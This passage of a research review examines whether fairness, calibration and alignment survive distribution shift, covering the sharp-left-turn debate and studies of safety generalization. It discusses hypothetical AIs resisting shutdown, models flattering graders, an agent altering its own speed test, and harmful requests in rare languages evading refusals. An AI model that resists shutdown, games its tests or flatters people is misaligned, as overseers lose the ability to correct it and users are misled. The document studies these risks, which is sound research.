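The mutual information I(W; V) measures how much the trained model W depends on the particular people it trained on, where V is their inputs and group memberships. For the same mutual information, this bound is about 2.8 times as high with a 10–90 split between groups as with an even split. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) similarly concludes that a parity gap carries over from the sample to the population if the model adapts to the sample only to a limited degree and neither group is extremely small.

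Laakom and colleagues also trained networks on the reoffending data, with and without penalties for unfairness. All of them were less fair on new people than on the training sample, especially when the sample was small. Some penalties reduced this difference slightly, but others increased it, in some cases to twice what it was without a penalty.

A shift can make a correction for group differences worse than no correction. Suppose an unadjusted model flags one group more often than another by b<sub>S</sub> points on source data and b<sub>T</sub> points on target data, and developers remove the source difference by subtracting b<sub>S</sub>. If the correction has the same effect on target data, it changes the size of the gap there from |b<sub>T</sub>| to |b<sub>T</sub> − b<sub>S</sub>|. The correction therefore helps only if the target difference has the same direction as the source difference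 and is more than half as large. For example, a correction of 12 points reduces a target gap of 10 to 2 but increases a gap of 4 to 8. If the model instead flags the other group more often by 4 points on target data, the correction increases the gap to 16.

This may be what happened when Schrouff and colleagues equalised error rates between age groups in intensive care. In the cardiac units, the adjusted model was less fair than the unadjusted one. Patients aged 45 to 64 had below-average accuracy in the general units but above-average accuracy in the cardiac units, where a correction in their favour would have been in the wrong direction. A fixed temperature can also correct in the wrong direction when data change. But in the national census data, the difference between White and Black people hardly changed between 2014 and 2018, and the 2014 cut-offs still worked in 2018.

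This explanation fits the skin model poorly. Its age gap grew from 1 to 13 points in Colombia, but Schrouff and colleagues describe no fairness constraint in its training, so there was no fitted correction that could have stopped working.

### The task and the constraint need different things to stay the same

A change in the data can affect fairness without affecting the best way to do the task, and the reverse can also happen. Schrouff and colleagues list conditions that guarantee each measure stays the same. Let X be the model's inputs, Y the true outcome, A the patient's group, and D the patient's dataset, either source or target. Then X ⊥ D | A means that, among patients in the same group, the inputs have the same distribution in both datasets.

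| What stays the same | Condition | Meaning for the pneumonia model |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate for each kind of input | Y ⊥ D \| X | The same image implies the same chance of pneumonia at both hospitals |
| Demographic parity gap | X ⊥ D \| A | Patients of the same age have the same mix of images at both hospitals |
| Equalized odds gap | X ⊥ D \| Y, A | Patients of the same age and with the same diagnosis have the same mix of images at both hospitals |

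The condition for errors covers each kind of input separately. Overall accuracy can still fall if difficult images become more common.

For example, suppose that 80% of X-rays with a shadow on the lung come from patients with pneumonia, compared with 5% of those without a shadow. The best rule is to flag every X-ray with a shadow. At the source hospital, 30% of younger patients and 30% of older patients have a shadow, so the parity gap is zero. The rule is wrong for 20% of images with a shadow and 5% of the others, so its accuracy is 90.5%.

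At a second hospital, a shadow is just as likely to mean pneumonia, but 50% of older patients have a shadow. Flagging every shadow is still the best rule. If the two age groups are equally large, accuracy falls by only 1.5 points, to 89%, while the parity gap grows from zero to 20 points. The equalized odds gap also grows, from zero to about 9 points, because the share of older patients with a shadow changes even among those with the same diagnosis.

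At a third hospital, the images are the same as at the source, but doctors record most of these illnesses under a different code, so only 30% of images with a shadow now carry the label "pneumonia". The old rule still flags 30% of each age group, so the parity constraint still holds with a gap of zero, but accuracy falls by 15 points to 75.5%. The most accurate rule would now be to flag nobody, which would be right for 87.5% of patients.

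When outcome rates change separately within each group, equalized odds carry over, as noted earlier, but demographic parity can drift. If π is the share of a group that has the disease, the share that the model flags is

$$\mathrm{FPR} + \pi\,(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}).$$

*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* proves that a model that is better than chance in both groups can keep demographic parity only if the two groups' base rates change in one exact proportion. The pneumonia model's TPR − FPR was 85 points for younger patients and 72 for older ones, so it would keep parity only if pneumonia prevalence rose 11.8 points among older patients for every 10-point rise among younger ones.

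Its simulations match the theory. As outcome rates moved further from their original values, the equalized odds gap stayed at about 3 points, while the parity gap rose from almost zero to more than 20. Resetting the cut-offs for the new rates largely restored parity but raised the equalized odds gap to about 15 points. The researchers also resampled an income dataset to vary its outcome rates. An unadjusted model's parity gap was 14.9 points when 20% of one group and 25% of the other had high incomes, and 21.6 points when the rates were 8% and 45%. The researchers constructed these shifts to satisfy the theory's assumption, so the results show what happens under such shifts but not how common they are.

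Real data rarely satisfy any one condition exactly. Schrouff and colleagues tested which relationships had changed by weighting patients so that the factors influencing each variable matched across datasets, then comparing averages. In the skin data, the patients' ages, the frequency of 3 of the 27 diagnoses among similar patients, and the images for a given diagnosis had all changed. So none of the three conditions held, and both accuracy and fairness across ages got worse.

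In the intensive care data, the cardiac patients differed in age, sex, earlier illnesses and treatment. But among patients who were similar in these respects, the tests found no significant difference in how often a stay was long. This is roughly the condition for stable errors, and it fits the finding that accuracy held up while the gap between men and women widened. The support is weak, because a test of averages can miss other changes.

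A measure may stay the same even when a causal condition fails. The causal conditions do not explain why equality of opportunity stayed stable in the census data, where the relation between people's jobs and incomes had changed. They also cannot explain why the same shift affects two models differently when both were trained on the same data.

### Training leaves the property undetermined

Many different models can be equally accurate on source data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return any of these models. Which one it returns depends on arbitrary details, such as the random numbers used to start training, and the models can behave very differently on other data.

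Forecasting an epidemic is a simple example. Early on, the number of infections grows at a rate equal to the number of new infections each infected person causes per day, minus the rate at which people recover. If each person infects 0.4 others a day and stays infectious for 10 days, the growth rate is 0.4 − 1/10 = 0.3 per day. If each person infects 0.8 others a day for 2 days, the rate is also 0.8 − 1/2 = 0.3. Both models fit the early data equally well, but in the standard equations the first predicts that 40% of the population will be infected at the same time at the peak, and the second predicts 8%.

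To look for the same problem in large networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers on ImageNet using procedures that differed only in their random numbers. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger network already trained on 300 million images. The table gives the models' average accuracy on different test images and, in brackets, the standard deviation, which measures how much accuracy varied between models.

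| Test images | 50 ordinary networks | 30 larger networks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The models had nearly the same accuracy on the original images, but the ordinary networks' accuracy varied over 20 times as much on pixelated images. Accuracy on the original images had no clear relation to accuracy on the distorted ones. This does not contradict the linear relationship that Miller and colleagues found between accuracy on source data and accuracy on shifted data, because their models ranged from poor to excellent. When models have nearly the same source accuracy, the small differences in it predict little about how their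 accuracy will differ on shifted data.

These measurements concern accuracy, so underspecification is not limited to secondary properties. But training constrains a secondary property even less than accuracy if the loss does not include it. D'Amour and colleagues found examples in three areas.

Two of ten models trained to detect eye disease from photographs of the retina had nearly identical calibration on the four types of camera in the training data, but their calibration differed markedly on a fifth. Among another ten models, which identified skin conditions, accuracy varied more from model to model on some skin types than overall, so one model could look less fair than another trained by the same procedure. Chance could explain most of this variation, but probably not the variation on one of the darker skin types, which had 798 images (p = 0.03).

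The clearest example is a language experiment in which D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT five times from scratch, then fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. They checked whether the resulting 100 models rated "a doctor is walking" as more similar to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other occupations. The models all scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the main task, but the correlation between a model's gender associations and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. In a second task, deciding whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%, while the corresponding correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. A model's performance did not clearly predict how much it relied on gender in either task.

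Here gender is a shortcut, a feature that helps predict the answer in the source data but has no necessary connection to it. Adversarial training can make a model rely more on such features, as the tests with birds and their backgrounds suggested. A shortcut indicates underspecification only if the model could have done just as well without it.

D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with a skin cancer classifier that relied on ink. Doctors had drawn around the lesions they considered cancerous, perhaps using information missing from the photograph. The most accurate model on such data has to use the ink, and it will fail on unmarked lesions. Underspecification cannot explain this failure, because the training data favoured the wrong feature. Repeating the training helps to tell the two cases apart, because models should all fail in much the same way if the data favour the shortcut, whereas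 underspecified models should differ.

To fix the failure when the data favour a shortcut, developers have to change the data or accept lower accuracy on the source data. But when the models are underspecified, some of the equally accurate ones may already behave well on new data, so developers have to find them.

### Choosing between equally accurate models

A model's internal features may help developers choose between models with similar accuracy. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, trained many networks on CIFAR-10 and tested how well the networks' internal features could distinguish categories absent from training. Networks with almost the same CIFAR-10 accuracy differed markedly on the new categories. Inside a network, the images of one category form a cloud of points. Networks tended to do worse on new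 categories when these clouds varied in fewer of the directions that matter for telling categories apart, and this measure predicted performance on new categories much better than CIFAR-10 accuracy did.

Chou and colleagues also compared older and newer versions of 20 publicly available network designs, all trained on ImageNet. The newer versions were more accurate on ImageNet, but where the older version scored higher on two measures of the clouds' shape, it also did better on new datasets. These experiments test performance on the task itself, specifically whether a network's features are useful for new categories, so they do not show that the same measures would predict fairness.

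Yang and colleagues tested whether fairness gaps in chest X-ray models were related to the information about patients' groups in the models' internal features. They froze each model's features and trained a simple classifier to predict a patient's age band, sex or race from them. If this classifier did well, the features contained a lot of information about the patient's group. On source data, models with more of this information usually had larger fairness gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age in models that recognise patients with no disease, and 0.59 for sex in models that detect collapsed lungs.

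They then imitated a developer who has only source data. They kept the models whose overall AUROC was within 5% of the best ordinary model's and chose among them by eight different criteria. For each choice, they measured how far the model's fairness gap on new data exceeded the smallest gap among the available models, and averaged this excess over 42 combinations of dataset, task and patient grouping. The average excess was smaller when they chose the model whose features revealed least about patients' groups than when they chose the one with the smallest gap on source data. When they picked the fairest model on source data from each training method, the method that removes group information from the features had the smallest average gap on new data.

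Underspecification is a plausible explanation. Two models can have equally small fairness gaps on source data, one because it ignores a patient's group and the other because the effects of using that information happen to balance out. Only the first is likely to stay fair when the balance changes. But a model can contain information about a patient's group without using it, and the experiment does not show which models used it.

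Measurement noise is another possible explanation. A fairness gap depends only on errors among ill patients in two groups, while the classifier that predicts group membership can use every patient. Choosing the model with the smallest gap on the source data is therefore more likely to pick one that did well by chance than choosing the model with the least group information. Both explanations would lead to the same practical advice. Yang and colleagues add that group information is sometimes medically relevant, as sex is for breast cancer, and that it would be a mistake to remove it in those cases.

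### Which mechanisms predict that constraints fail first?

Small groups and fitted constraints both tend to make secondary properties worse. If a fairness gap starts near zero and a shift harms one group much more than the others, the gap will usually grow faster than accuracy falls. But the gap can shrink if the harmed group was ahead. If a group starts 10 points ahead and loses 15 while the other group stays the same, it ends up 5 points behind, which halves the gap.

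Fitting applies to more properties. Developers tune cut-offs, temperatures and attack resistance on source data until they look as good as possible, so most changes can only make them worse. But developers also tune the task on source data, so fitting alone does not imply that the constraint will worsen more than accuracy. In experiments by Cotter and colleagues, for example, the error rate sometimes rose by more than the constraint violation.

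Under the causal conditions, either the constraint or the task can fail first. A change in the mix of patients can break demographic parity and leave the best predictor intact, while a change in how doctors record diagnoses can do the opposite. A developer who knows which change to expect can predict which property is at risk, but there is no reason to assume it will usually be the constraint.

Underspecification mainly predicts that models will differ more from one another after a shift. Some may become fairer or better calibrated and others worse, even if the average stays the same. This can help explain why fairness on source data was a poor guide to fairness elsewhere in some of the chest X-ray tests. If developers pick the model that looks best on source data, that model will tend to get worse after a shift, because part of its advantage is specific to those data.

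## Is the alignment of a large model a property of the same kind?

The alignment of a large model is only partly the same kind of property as fairness or calibration. It is similar in that developers mostly add it late, they can check it only on limited data, and a model can score well on difficult tasks without it. But honesty, one part of alignment, is a disposition rather than a statistic about a population. A capable model can also understand what honesty means, and its own actions affect which situations it encounters. The classical results therefore suggest ways alignment might fail, but they cannot show how often it will.

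Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word in a large amount of text, which gives it most of its knowledge. They then train it on examples of good answers and on grades of its own answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the model's answers, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and further training makes highly rated answers more likely. The model's capabilities are skills, such as writing software or proving theorems, while its alignment properties are dispositions, such as honesty, refusing to help with crimes, or letting people switch it off.

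### The case that capabilities generalize further

In 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that capabilities generalize further than alignment. He was writing about future systems that can master fields such as physics and bioengineering without being trained specifically for their most impressive feats.

Soares argues that good reasoning is much the same in every field, so many different training tasks teach a system the same lessons about how to think accurately. A system that has learned enough of these lessons becomes competent far outside its training. But the same reasoning can serve almost any goal, so Soares calls the goal a "free parameter", and he sees no equally strong force pulling it towards what the developers intended. Almost any goal also gives a capable system a reason to avoid being switched off, so greater skill works against some of the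 constraints developers have trained into it. The "sharp left turn" is Soares's term for the point at which skills leap ahead and alignment fails.

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky attributes the asymmetry to feedback. If a system has a wrong belief, its predictions fail, so "reality hits back". But its goal can match the developers' intentions in the training cases and differ elsewhere without any of its predictions failing.

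For example, suppose a model that designs bridges has learned a wrong formula for the load on a beam and a habit of flattering its clients. If each project has a 5% chance of exposing the wrong formula, the chance that it is still undetected after 100 projects is 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.6%. The flattery may continue through all 100, because no measurement contradicts it and the clients enjoy it.

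Soares's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on more of their genes, which biologists call inclusive genetic fitness. Those ancestors could not reason about genes, so they evolved hunger and sexual desire instead. Their descendants became intelligent enough to understand evolution and land on the Moon, but they did not adopt genetic fitness as their goal. They invented condoms and still enjoy good food for its own sake.

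He also describes an invented company that trains AI systems in video games and simulations. The systems learn to pursue goals described in English, to let certain characters remove them from a game, and to answer moral questions correctly. The developers conclude that alignment is easy. Then one system becomes far more capable and starts to resist being switched off.

Soares therefore thinks that good answers to moral questions are not much evidence either way, because a system can know what people value without sharing those values. He admits that most of the advance evidence he expects is already available, so people who doubt his argument now may go on doubting it until it is too late. This also makes the argument hard to test on current models. For example, Evan Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, considers most current language models "pretty well aligned"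 but is still very worried about future ones.

### Do graders already reward the wrong thing?

In Soares's hypothetical, a company trains a model to behave well in familiar situations, but the model later stops behaving well. In a 2026 version of the argument, training often rewards the wrong thing from the start. Graders may prefer agreeable answers to sincere ones, and a model with good values would not always try to please them. Yudkowsky had argued earlier that human raters make systematic errors, so a model that learns perfectly from their feedback also learns their errors.

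Suppose graders compare an honest answer with a flattering one 1,000 times and wrongly prefer the flattering answer 100 times. A model that is always honest gives the preferred answer 900 times, while a model that has learned to predict the graders gives it all 1,000 times. More training of the same kind then strengthens the tendency to give whatever answer graders will prefer, even when it isn't honest, although the two models differ in only 100 cases.

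According to the same argument, flawed training does less damage to skill than to alignment, because general skill is useful for almost any task. A badly designed mathematics exercise still teaches some mathematics, and a model may even become cleverer by learning to cheat. A model that notices a mistake in its reasoning also has a motive to correct it, whatever its goals. But if it notices that it likes to flatter people, whether it tries to stop depends on its current values, which may favour flattery.

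The claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment can therefore describe two failures. A model might be honest in familiar situations and become dishonest in new ones, which is decay in the same sense as a growing fairness gap. Or it might never have been honest, only good at winning approval, and the new situation exposes an error in the original measurement. Better tests on familiar questions could detect a model that was never honest but could not rule out later decay.

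### Why alignment might generalize further instead

Beren Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, argues the opposite, on the grounds that judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about. Millidge started from a remark in an RLHF paper that reward models usually generalize better than the models they train.

Part of Millidge's case is that a reward model is often just a small addition to a large language model, which suggests that values are simple to represent once a model understands the world. People also write about their values constantly, so a language model learns about them from ordinary text. Millidge adds that checking a proof is easier than finding one, and that people can usually tell whether an imagined situation would be good long before they know how to achieve it. Young children, for instance, know what they want well before they can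 get it.

Millidge also points out that a system can be cautious about values. If it is unsure whether an outcome is good, it can assume the outcome is bad and avoid it. There is no equally simple rule for acting effectively when a system is unsure how the world works.

This caution helps only if the system reliably detects its own uncertainty. That can't be assumed, since many image classifiers remained too confident on unfamiliar images, though some newer ones did much better. The comparison with proofs is also limited, because a proof can be checked step by step against fixed rules, while Yudkowsky argues that people cannot tell from a powerful system's plan whether its real-world consequences will be good.

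Millidge's arguments mostly concern whether a model can learn and judge human values. Soares largely accepts that it can, but doubts that those values will guide what it does. Millidge acknowledges part of this gap, writing that it is not yet fully clear how to instil values in an agent. A more powerful model trained to maximise the reward can also find weaknesses in the reward model.

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of the debate, explains how both sides could be partly right. People can have preferences about things that nobody yet knows how to do. Byrnes, for example, does not know how to make a "super-plague" but is against making one. If developers can give an AI such preferences, those preferences can guide it well beyond its current abilities. Pessimists question whether they will survive as the AI acquires new ideas and options. Byrnes leans towards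 pessimism but regards the outcome as uncertain.

### How much does evolution show?

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects that ancient and modern humans are separate training runs. Each person's brain learns afresh from its own surroundings, and modern people learn in a modern environment. In the X-ray example, modern people resemble a new model trained with an old recipe at a different hospital, whereas distribution shift concerns one trained model that moves between hospitals.

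Pope also attributes the sudden growth of human abilities to culture. At a conservative two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, while evolution takes one step per generation. Before culture, almost everything an individual learned was lost at death. Pope estimates that once people could pass on even one ten-thousandth of it, culture advanced about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. AI developers already put most of their computation into training one large model, so no similar gain is available from preserving learning that would otherwise be lost.

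Pope therefore expects most alignment techniques to keep working as capabilities improve, though engineers will have to do some ordinary work to adapt them. Pope sees more risk in systems that repeatedly refine their own training data, because the feedback could gradually shift their values away from human ones.

These objections considerably weaken the analogy with evolution, but they do not apply to the argument about feedback, which does not depend on it. Yudkowsky replies to critics that evolution is the only known case of an optimisation process producing general intelligence. That is a reason to take the case seriously, but one case that differs from AI training in known ways is weak evidence of what usually happens.

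It is not clear that evolution failed. People in most countries have too few children to replace themselves, yet humans have not died out and many still want children. Byrnes imagines a designer who creates humans, leaves them alone for 100,000 years and then returns. She would certainly be surprised, but whether she would be pleased depends on what goal we imagine she had. Byrnes expects AI developers to be similarly surprised, although they can supervise their systems far more closely than she supervised humans.

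### Similarities to classical secondary properties

Developers usually add alignment after a model has acquired most of its knowledge, much as they choose cut-off scores or a temperature for a finished classifier. But alignment training changes the network itself, while a temperature is one number outside it. Resistance to attacks is usually trained into a classifier from the start and still declined on new data, so adding a property late cannot be the only cause of such failures.

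A model can also do well on much of what developers measure without being aligned. To predict text well, a model must predict both lies and true statements, and a dishonest model could still write excellent software. Similarly, a diagnostic model can be accurate overall without being equally accurate for old and young patients.

In both cases, developers have to test the property on data that differ from the data where it matters. For language models, the most important target data may also be dangerous to collect. In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), Joe Carlsmith calls situations in which an AI has a genuine opportunity to go rogue successfully "dangerous inputs". Developers first have to secure good behaviour on safe inputs and then hope to extend it to dangerous ones. They cannot safely check the result the way a hospital checks a classifier, by labelling a few hundred of its own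 X-rays, because that would mean giving an AI hundreds of real opportunities to seize power.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), a reply to a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, Carlsmith argues that an AI with very alien motivations could still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. This requirement is weaker than human-like values in every possible situation. It is like requiring a classifier to be fair at the hospitals that will use it, rather than in every conceivable population.

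### Where the comparison breaks down

A fairness gap exists only across many decisions, whereas each answer can be honest or dishonest, and a model can represent honesty as a concept. Qureshi, summarising Owain Evans's work, reports that traits such as sycophancy have internal representations that researchers can monitor and manipulate. A model that uses a general concept of honesty could apply it to questions unlike any in its training, which a fitted cut-off score cannot do. But finding a representation of honesty in a model does not prove that the model uses it, and the same is true of patients' age or sex in the X-ray models.

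But the measured rate of dishonesty, like a fairness gap, can change with the mix of cases. Suppose a model lies when answering 1% of ordinary questions and 20% of questions about its own mistakes. If questions about its mistakes rise from 5% to 50% of all questions, the overall rate of lying rises from about 2% to 10.5%, although the model has not changed.

Another difference is that most classical models learned from one collection of images or records, while a language model trains on text about an enormous range of situations before alignment training begins. Broad earlier training helped image classifiers stay calibrated on new data, and it may help alignment too. But a language model also learns from it how liars and manipulators act, so breadth alone does not determine how the model will behave. *Broadening the training set for alignment* compares ethical judgement with object recognition,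 since either can fail to generalize from its training examples, but calls the analogy loose because alignment should rest on much richer representations.

A classifier also has no influence over which X-rays it receives, whereas an agent, a model that takes actions over many steps, helps to create its own target data. If v(f, x) measures how badly model f behaves in situation x, its average violation is

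$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_T}[v(f,x)] \ \text{ for a classifier, but } \ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_f}[v(f,x)] \ \text{ for an agent,}$$

where P<sub>T</sub> is a target distribution that does not depend on the model and P<sub>f</sub> is one that does. For example, an agent that is trying to make a program faster might discover a way to alter the test that measures its speed. A less skilled agent would never have met that temptation.

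Byrnes calls such changes self-generated distribution shifts and expects them to grow as AI systems develop new ideas and technologies on their own. In the classical studies, a shift usually made the model worse at its task, whereas an agent's good behaviour might fail because its skills have improved.

The argument about feedback also requires a system that can learn from its failures or at least notice them. The classifiers in the earlier studies mostly stayed fixed after training and received no feedback that could correct their inaccuracy or their unfairness. Their results therefore cannot confirm or refute Soares and Yudkowsky's central claim.

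Skill and good behaviour are hard to separate. A model cannot refuse to help with a poisoning if it doesn't recognise that the request involves one, and a false answer may come from ignorance rather than dishonesty. To measure excess decay in honesty, researchers would have to establish what the model knows. Suppose it knows the answers to 95 of 100 familiar questions and gives 94 of them truthfully, a rate of 99%. On 100 unfamiliar questions, it knows 80 answers and gives 72 truthfully, a rate of 90%. It gives 22 fewer truthful answers on the unfamiliar questions, but it would have given about 79 if it had been as honest as on the familiar ones, so reduced honesty accounts for only about 7 of the 22.

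### Do the classical mechanisms apply?

Averages can hide failures of alignment. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and a model goes from refusing 99% of such requests to refusing 50%, the share of all requests that it handles well falls by only about 0.05 percentage points. A drop this small explains why developers might miss the failure, but not why it happened.

Alignment could also plausibly fail because it was fitted to source data. A model might learn to refuse requests worded like the harmful examples in its training, and then comply with a harmful request worded differently or refuse a harmless one worded similarly. This risk would be lower if the model relied on a general concept of harm.

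Skill and good behaviour also depend on different things staying the same, as the primary task and a fairness constraint do. Skill at physics relies on laws that are the same everywhere, while the right response to a medical question may depend on who is asking and why. But good behaviour can also be the more stable of the two, since the rule against helping a murderer stays the same while knowledge of current events quickly goes out of date.

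Underspecification is closest to Soares's argument, since a free parameter is something training leaves undetermined. But an underspecified model may or may not behave well in new situations. Soares expects failure by default because he also claims that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to resist control.

If graders reward flattery, the problem is instead similar to that of the skin cancer classifier that relied on doctors' ink marks. Choosing among equally skilled models would then help little unless the developers also corrected the grades.

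## On unfamiliar inputs, do language models lose good behaviour before they lose skill?

On unfamiliar inputs, language models sometimes lose good behaviour before skill, depending on the model, its training and the kind of input. The clearest losses of good behaviour occur when people make harmful requests in languages other than English. Very long inputs often damage skill as well, and with some training methods safety carries over fully to new prompts. Few studies measure both behaviour and skill on the same inputs. All the tests below use models whose weights stay fixed after alignment training, so they don't cover the damage that further training can do to alignment.

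### Separating lost alignment from lost skill

If a model trained on English instructions does badly on Spanish ones, it may have failed to apply what it learned, or it may not know Spanish. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, proposed a way to tell these apart. They studied reward models, which judge which of two answers better follows an instruction. They trained each model on one dataset and tested it on another. To find out what the model was capable of, they also trained a copy on up to 650 examples of the target data. Their measure, elicitation, is

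$$\text{elicitation} = \frac{\text{target accuracy after training on source data}}{\text{target accuracy after training on target data}}.$$

For example, a model trained to judge answers to Python programming problems was 84% accurate on questions about US history. Its elicitation was 87%, which implies that a copy trained on the history questions reached about 97%. So lack of skill accounts for only about 3 of the model's 16 percentage points of error.

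Elicitation includes lucky guesses, so a fully capable model that guesses between two answers still has an elicitation of 50%. If we count only accuracy above chance, the programming model kept 34 of a possible 47 points, or about 72%. Training on the target data may also teach the copy something new, which would make the original model's alignment look worse than it was.

Clymer and colleagues created 69 shifts. Elicitation averaged 85% on those that changed the subject, difficulty or language of the instructions, but only 53%, little better than guessing, on those that contained traps. In one trap, the instruction forbade something but mentioned a $100 reward for doing it anyway, and the models often scored the disobedient answer higher. Models trained on general instructions also did poorly on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Capability was close to 100%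 on most of the target datasets, so lack of skill cannot explain these failures.

The models may have learned to favour answers that resemble ordinary internet text. A rule that always picks the more predictable answer agreed with the trained model in 70% of cases, while the trained model was right in only 66%. Larger models did better on the ordinary shifts but no better on the traps.

These results support the worry that a model can have the skill to identify the right answer and still not apply the standard its developers intended. But the researchers designed the traps to expose failures, so the average does not show how often models fail in normal use. Reward models only choose between answers, and the largest one tested had 30 billion parameters, far fewer than current models are thought to have.

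Later work tests models that write their own answers. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios, many of them conversations in which the pressure on the model increases. In one, a user with a flawed business plan claims relevant experience to get the model to withdraw its criticism. Individual models handled between 42.8% and 90.0% of the scenarios well. Models that did well in one category, such as honesty, tended to do well in others, such as accepting correction.

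Petrova and Burden did not measure skill on the same scenarios or test the models without pressure, so their results cannot show whether good behaviour fell before skill. They cite a finding from MASK, another honesty test, that honesty does not correlate with general capability. This fits the result that larger reward models were no better at avoiding traps.

### Do all training methods preserve safety?

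Whether safety carries over to new prompts depends heavily on the training method. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) trained LLaMA-7B to imitate good answers, then trained it further with several preference-based methods on a mixture of ordinary instructions and safety examples. Of these methods, PPO is the reinforcement learning algorithm commonly used in RLHF. DPO learns directly from pairs of better and worse answers, with no separate reward model. KTO needs only a good or bad label for each answer, and ORPO combines preference learning with imitation.

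A larger model judged whether each answer was at least as good as a reference answer. Proactivity here means offering a useful alternative when refusing a harmful request. The table gives the points lost on two unfamiliar datasets, so a negative number means the model did better on the new data.

| Training | Factuality | Safety | Conciseness | Proactivity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 14.1, 0.3 | 27.1, 48.8 | 12.9, 9.8 | 41.0, 50.4 | −3.8, −6.9 |
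| DPO | 14.6, −1.6 | 7.7, 0.0 | 17.3, 17.8 | 34.1, 34.3 | −4.7, −11.9 |
| PPO | 17.3, 1.7 | 9.2, −4.6 | 5.8, 5.5 | 14.1, 34.8 | −3.3, −6.6 |
| KTO | 12.5, −5.6 | 17.7, 21.0 | 5.2, −1.0 | 45.3, 58.6 | −3.3, −6.6 |
| ORPO | 16.0, 3.1 | 20.9, 27.5 | 11.9, 7.5 | 43.6, 55.0 | −4.6, −6.9 |

With DPO and PPO, safety fell by fewer points than factuality on the first pair of datasets. On the second pair, safety did not fall with DPO and improved with PPO. With KTO and ORPO, safety fell further than factuality on both pairs. However, Janiak and colleagues measured factuality on ordinary prompts and safety on harmful ones, so they did not measure skill and safety on the same inputs. One set of new prompts may have been harder than the other.

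The model trained only by imitation, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 17.4% of the familiar harmful prompts, 57.9% of the first new set and 91.4% of the second. The new prompts were therefore much harder. The rates were 1.9%, 12.6% and 2.6% with DPO, and 7.4%, 39.0% and 50.1% with ORPO.

ORPO's safety score fell on the new prompts, but its training reduced harmful answers by 19 and 41 percentage points there, compared with 10 on familiar prompts. ORPO prevented 57% of the harmful answers on familiar prompts but only 33% and 45% on the new sets, while DPO prevented 89% on familiar prompts and 78% and 97% on the new sets. At the same low randomness setting, none of the models wrongly refused more than 2.2% of requests, so they did not achieve these reductions by refusing everything.

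The large losses in proactivity are harder to interpret. For the new harmful prompts, Janiak and colleagues had a much larger model write the reference answers and then corrected them by hand. These answers are detailed and constructive, especially in the second dataset, so part of the loss may reflect a stricter comparison.

### Harmful requests in less-used languages

Developers do much of their safety training and testing in English, so other languages are a natural test of whether good behaviour carries over. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on harmful and harmless requests in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages common on the web, such as English and Japanese, but only 43.9% in rare ones, such as Yoruba and Khmer. They refused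 only 9.8% of harmless requests in the rare languages. *AfriGuard* (2026) likewise found that models refused unsafe prompts less often in ten African languages than in English translation.

Such results do not show that skill survived, because a model that does not refuse may still give a useless answer. Aziz and colleagues also report that the models scored between 23% and 35% on a multiple-choice knowledge test in four of the rare languages, where guessing would give about 25%. The test questions differed from the harmful requests, but the scores suggest that the models had little skill in these languages.

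Larger models keep more of their skill. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) scored the correctness of answers from 1 to 5. Between common and rare languages, the average fell from 3.93 to 2.67 for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and from 4.60 to 4.01 for one with 70 billion. Measured from the minimum score of 1, the smaller model kept 57% of its score. In the tests by Aziz and colleagues, the refusal rate of a Llama model of the same size fell from 83.5% to 32.5%, which is only 39% of its original level. This suggests that refusals fell more than skill, but the comparison is rough because the two studies used different languages and prompts.

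The best evidence comes from *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026), which tested models on harmful requests, harmless requests and comprehension in one setting. The study gave ten models 296 harmful requests in seven languages, each with the address of a web page that would help carry it out. A model could refuse to open the page, or open it and then refuse to help. The web page stayed in English, so only the language of the request changed.

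| Models | Share of pages opened: English → Chinese and Hindi → four less-used languages | Harmful answers after opening, same order |
|---|---|---|
| Four commercial models | 39.1% → 43.7% → 70.9% | 46.5% → 67.2% → 60.7% |
| Two open models, 27–31 billion parameters | 33.1% → 41.0% → 39.9% | 56.0% → 64.2% → 62.8% |
| Four open models, 3–14 billion parameters | 61.7% → 75.6% → 92.1% | 64.3% → 58.4% → 52.7% |

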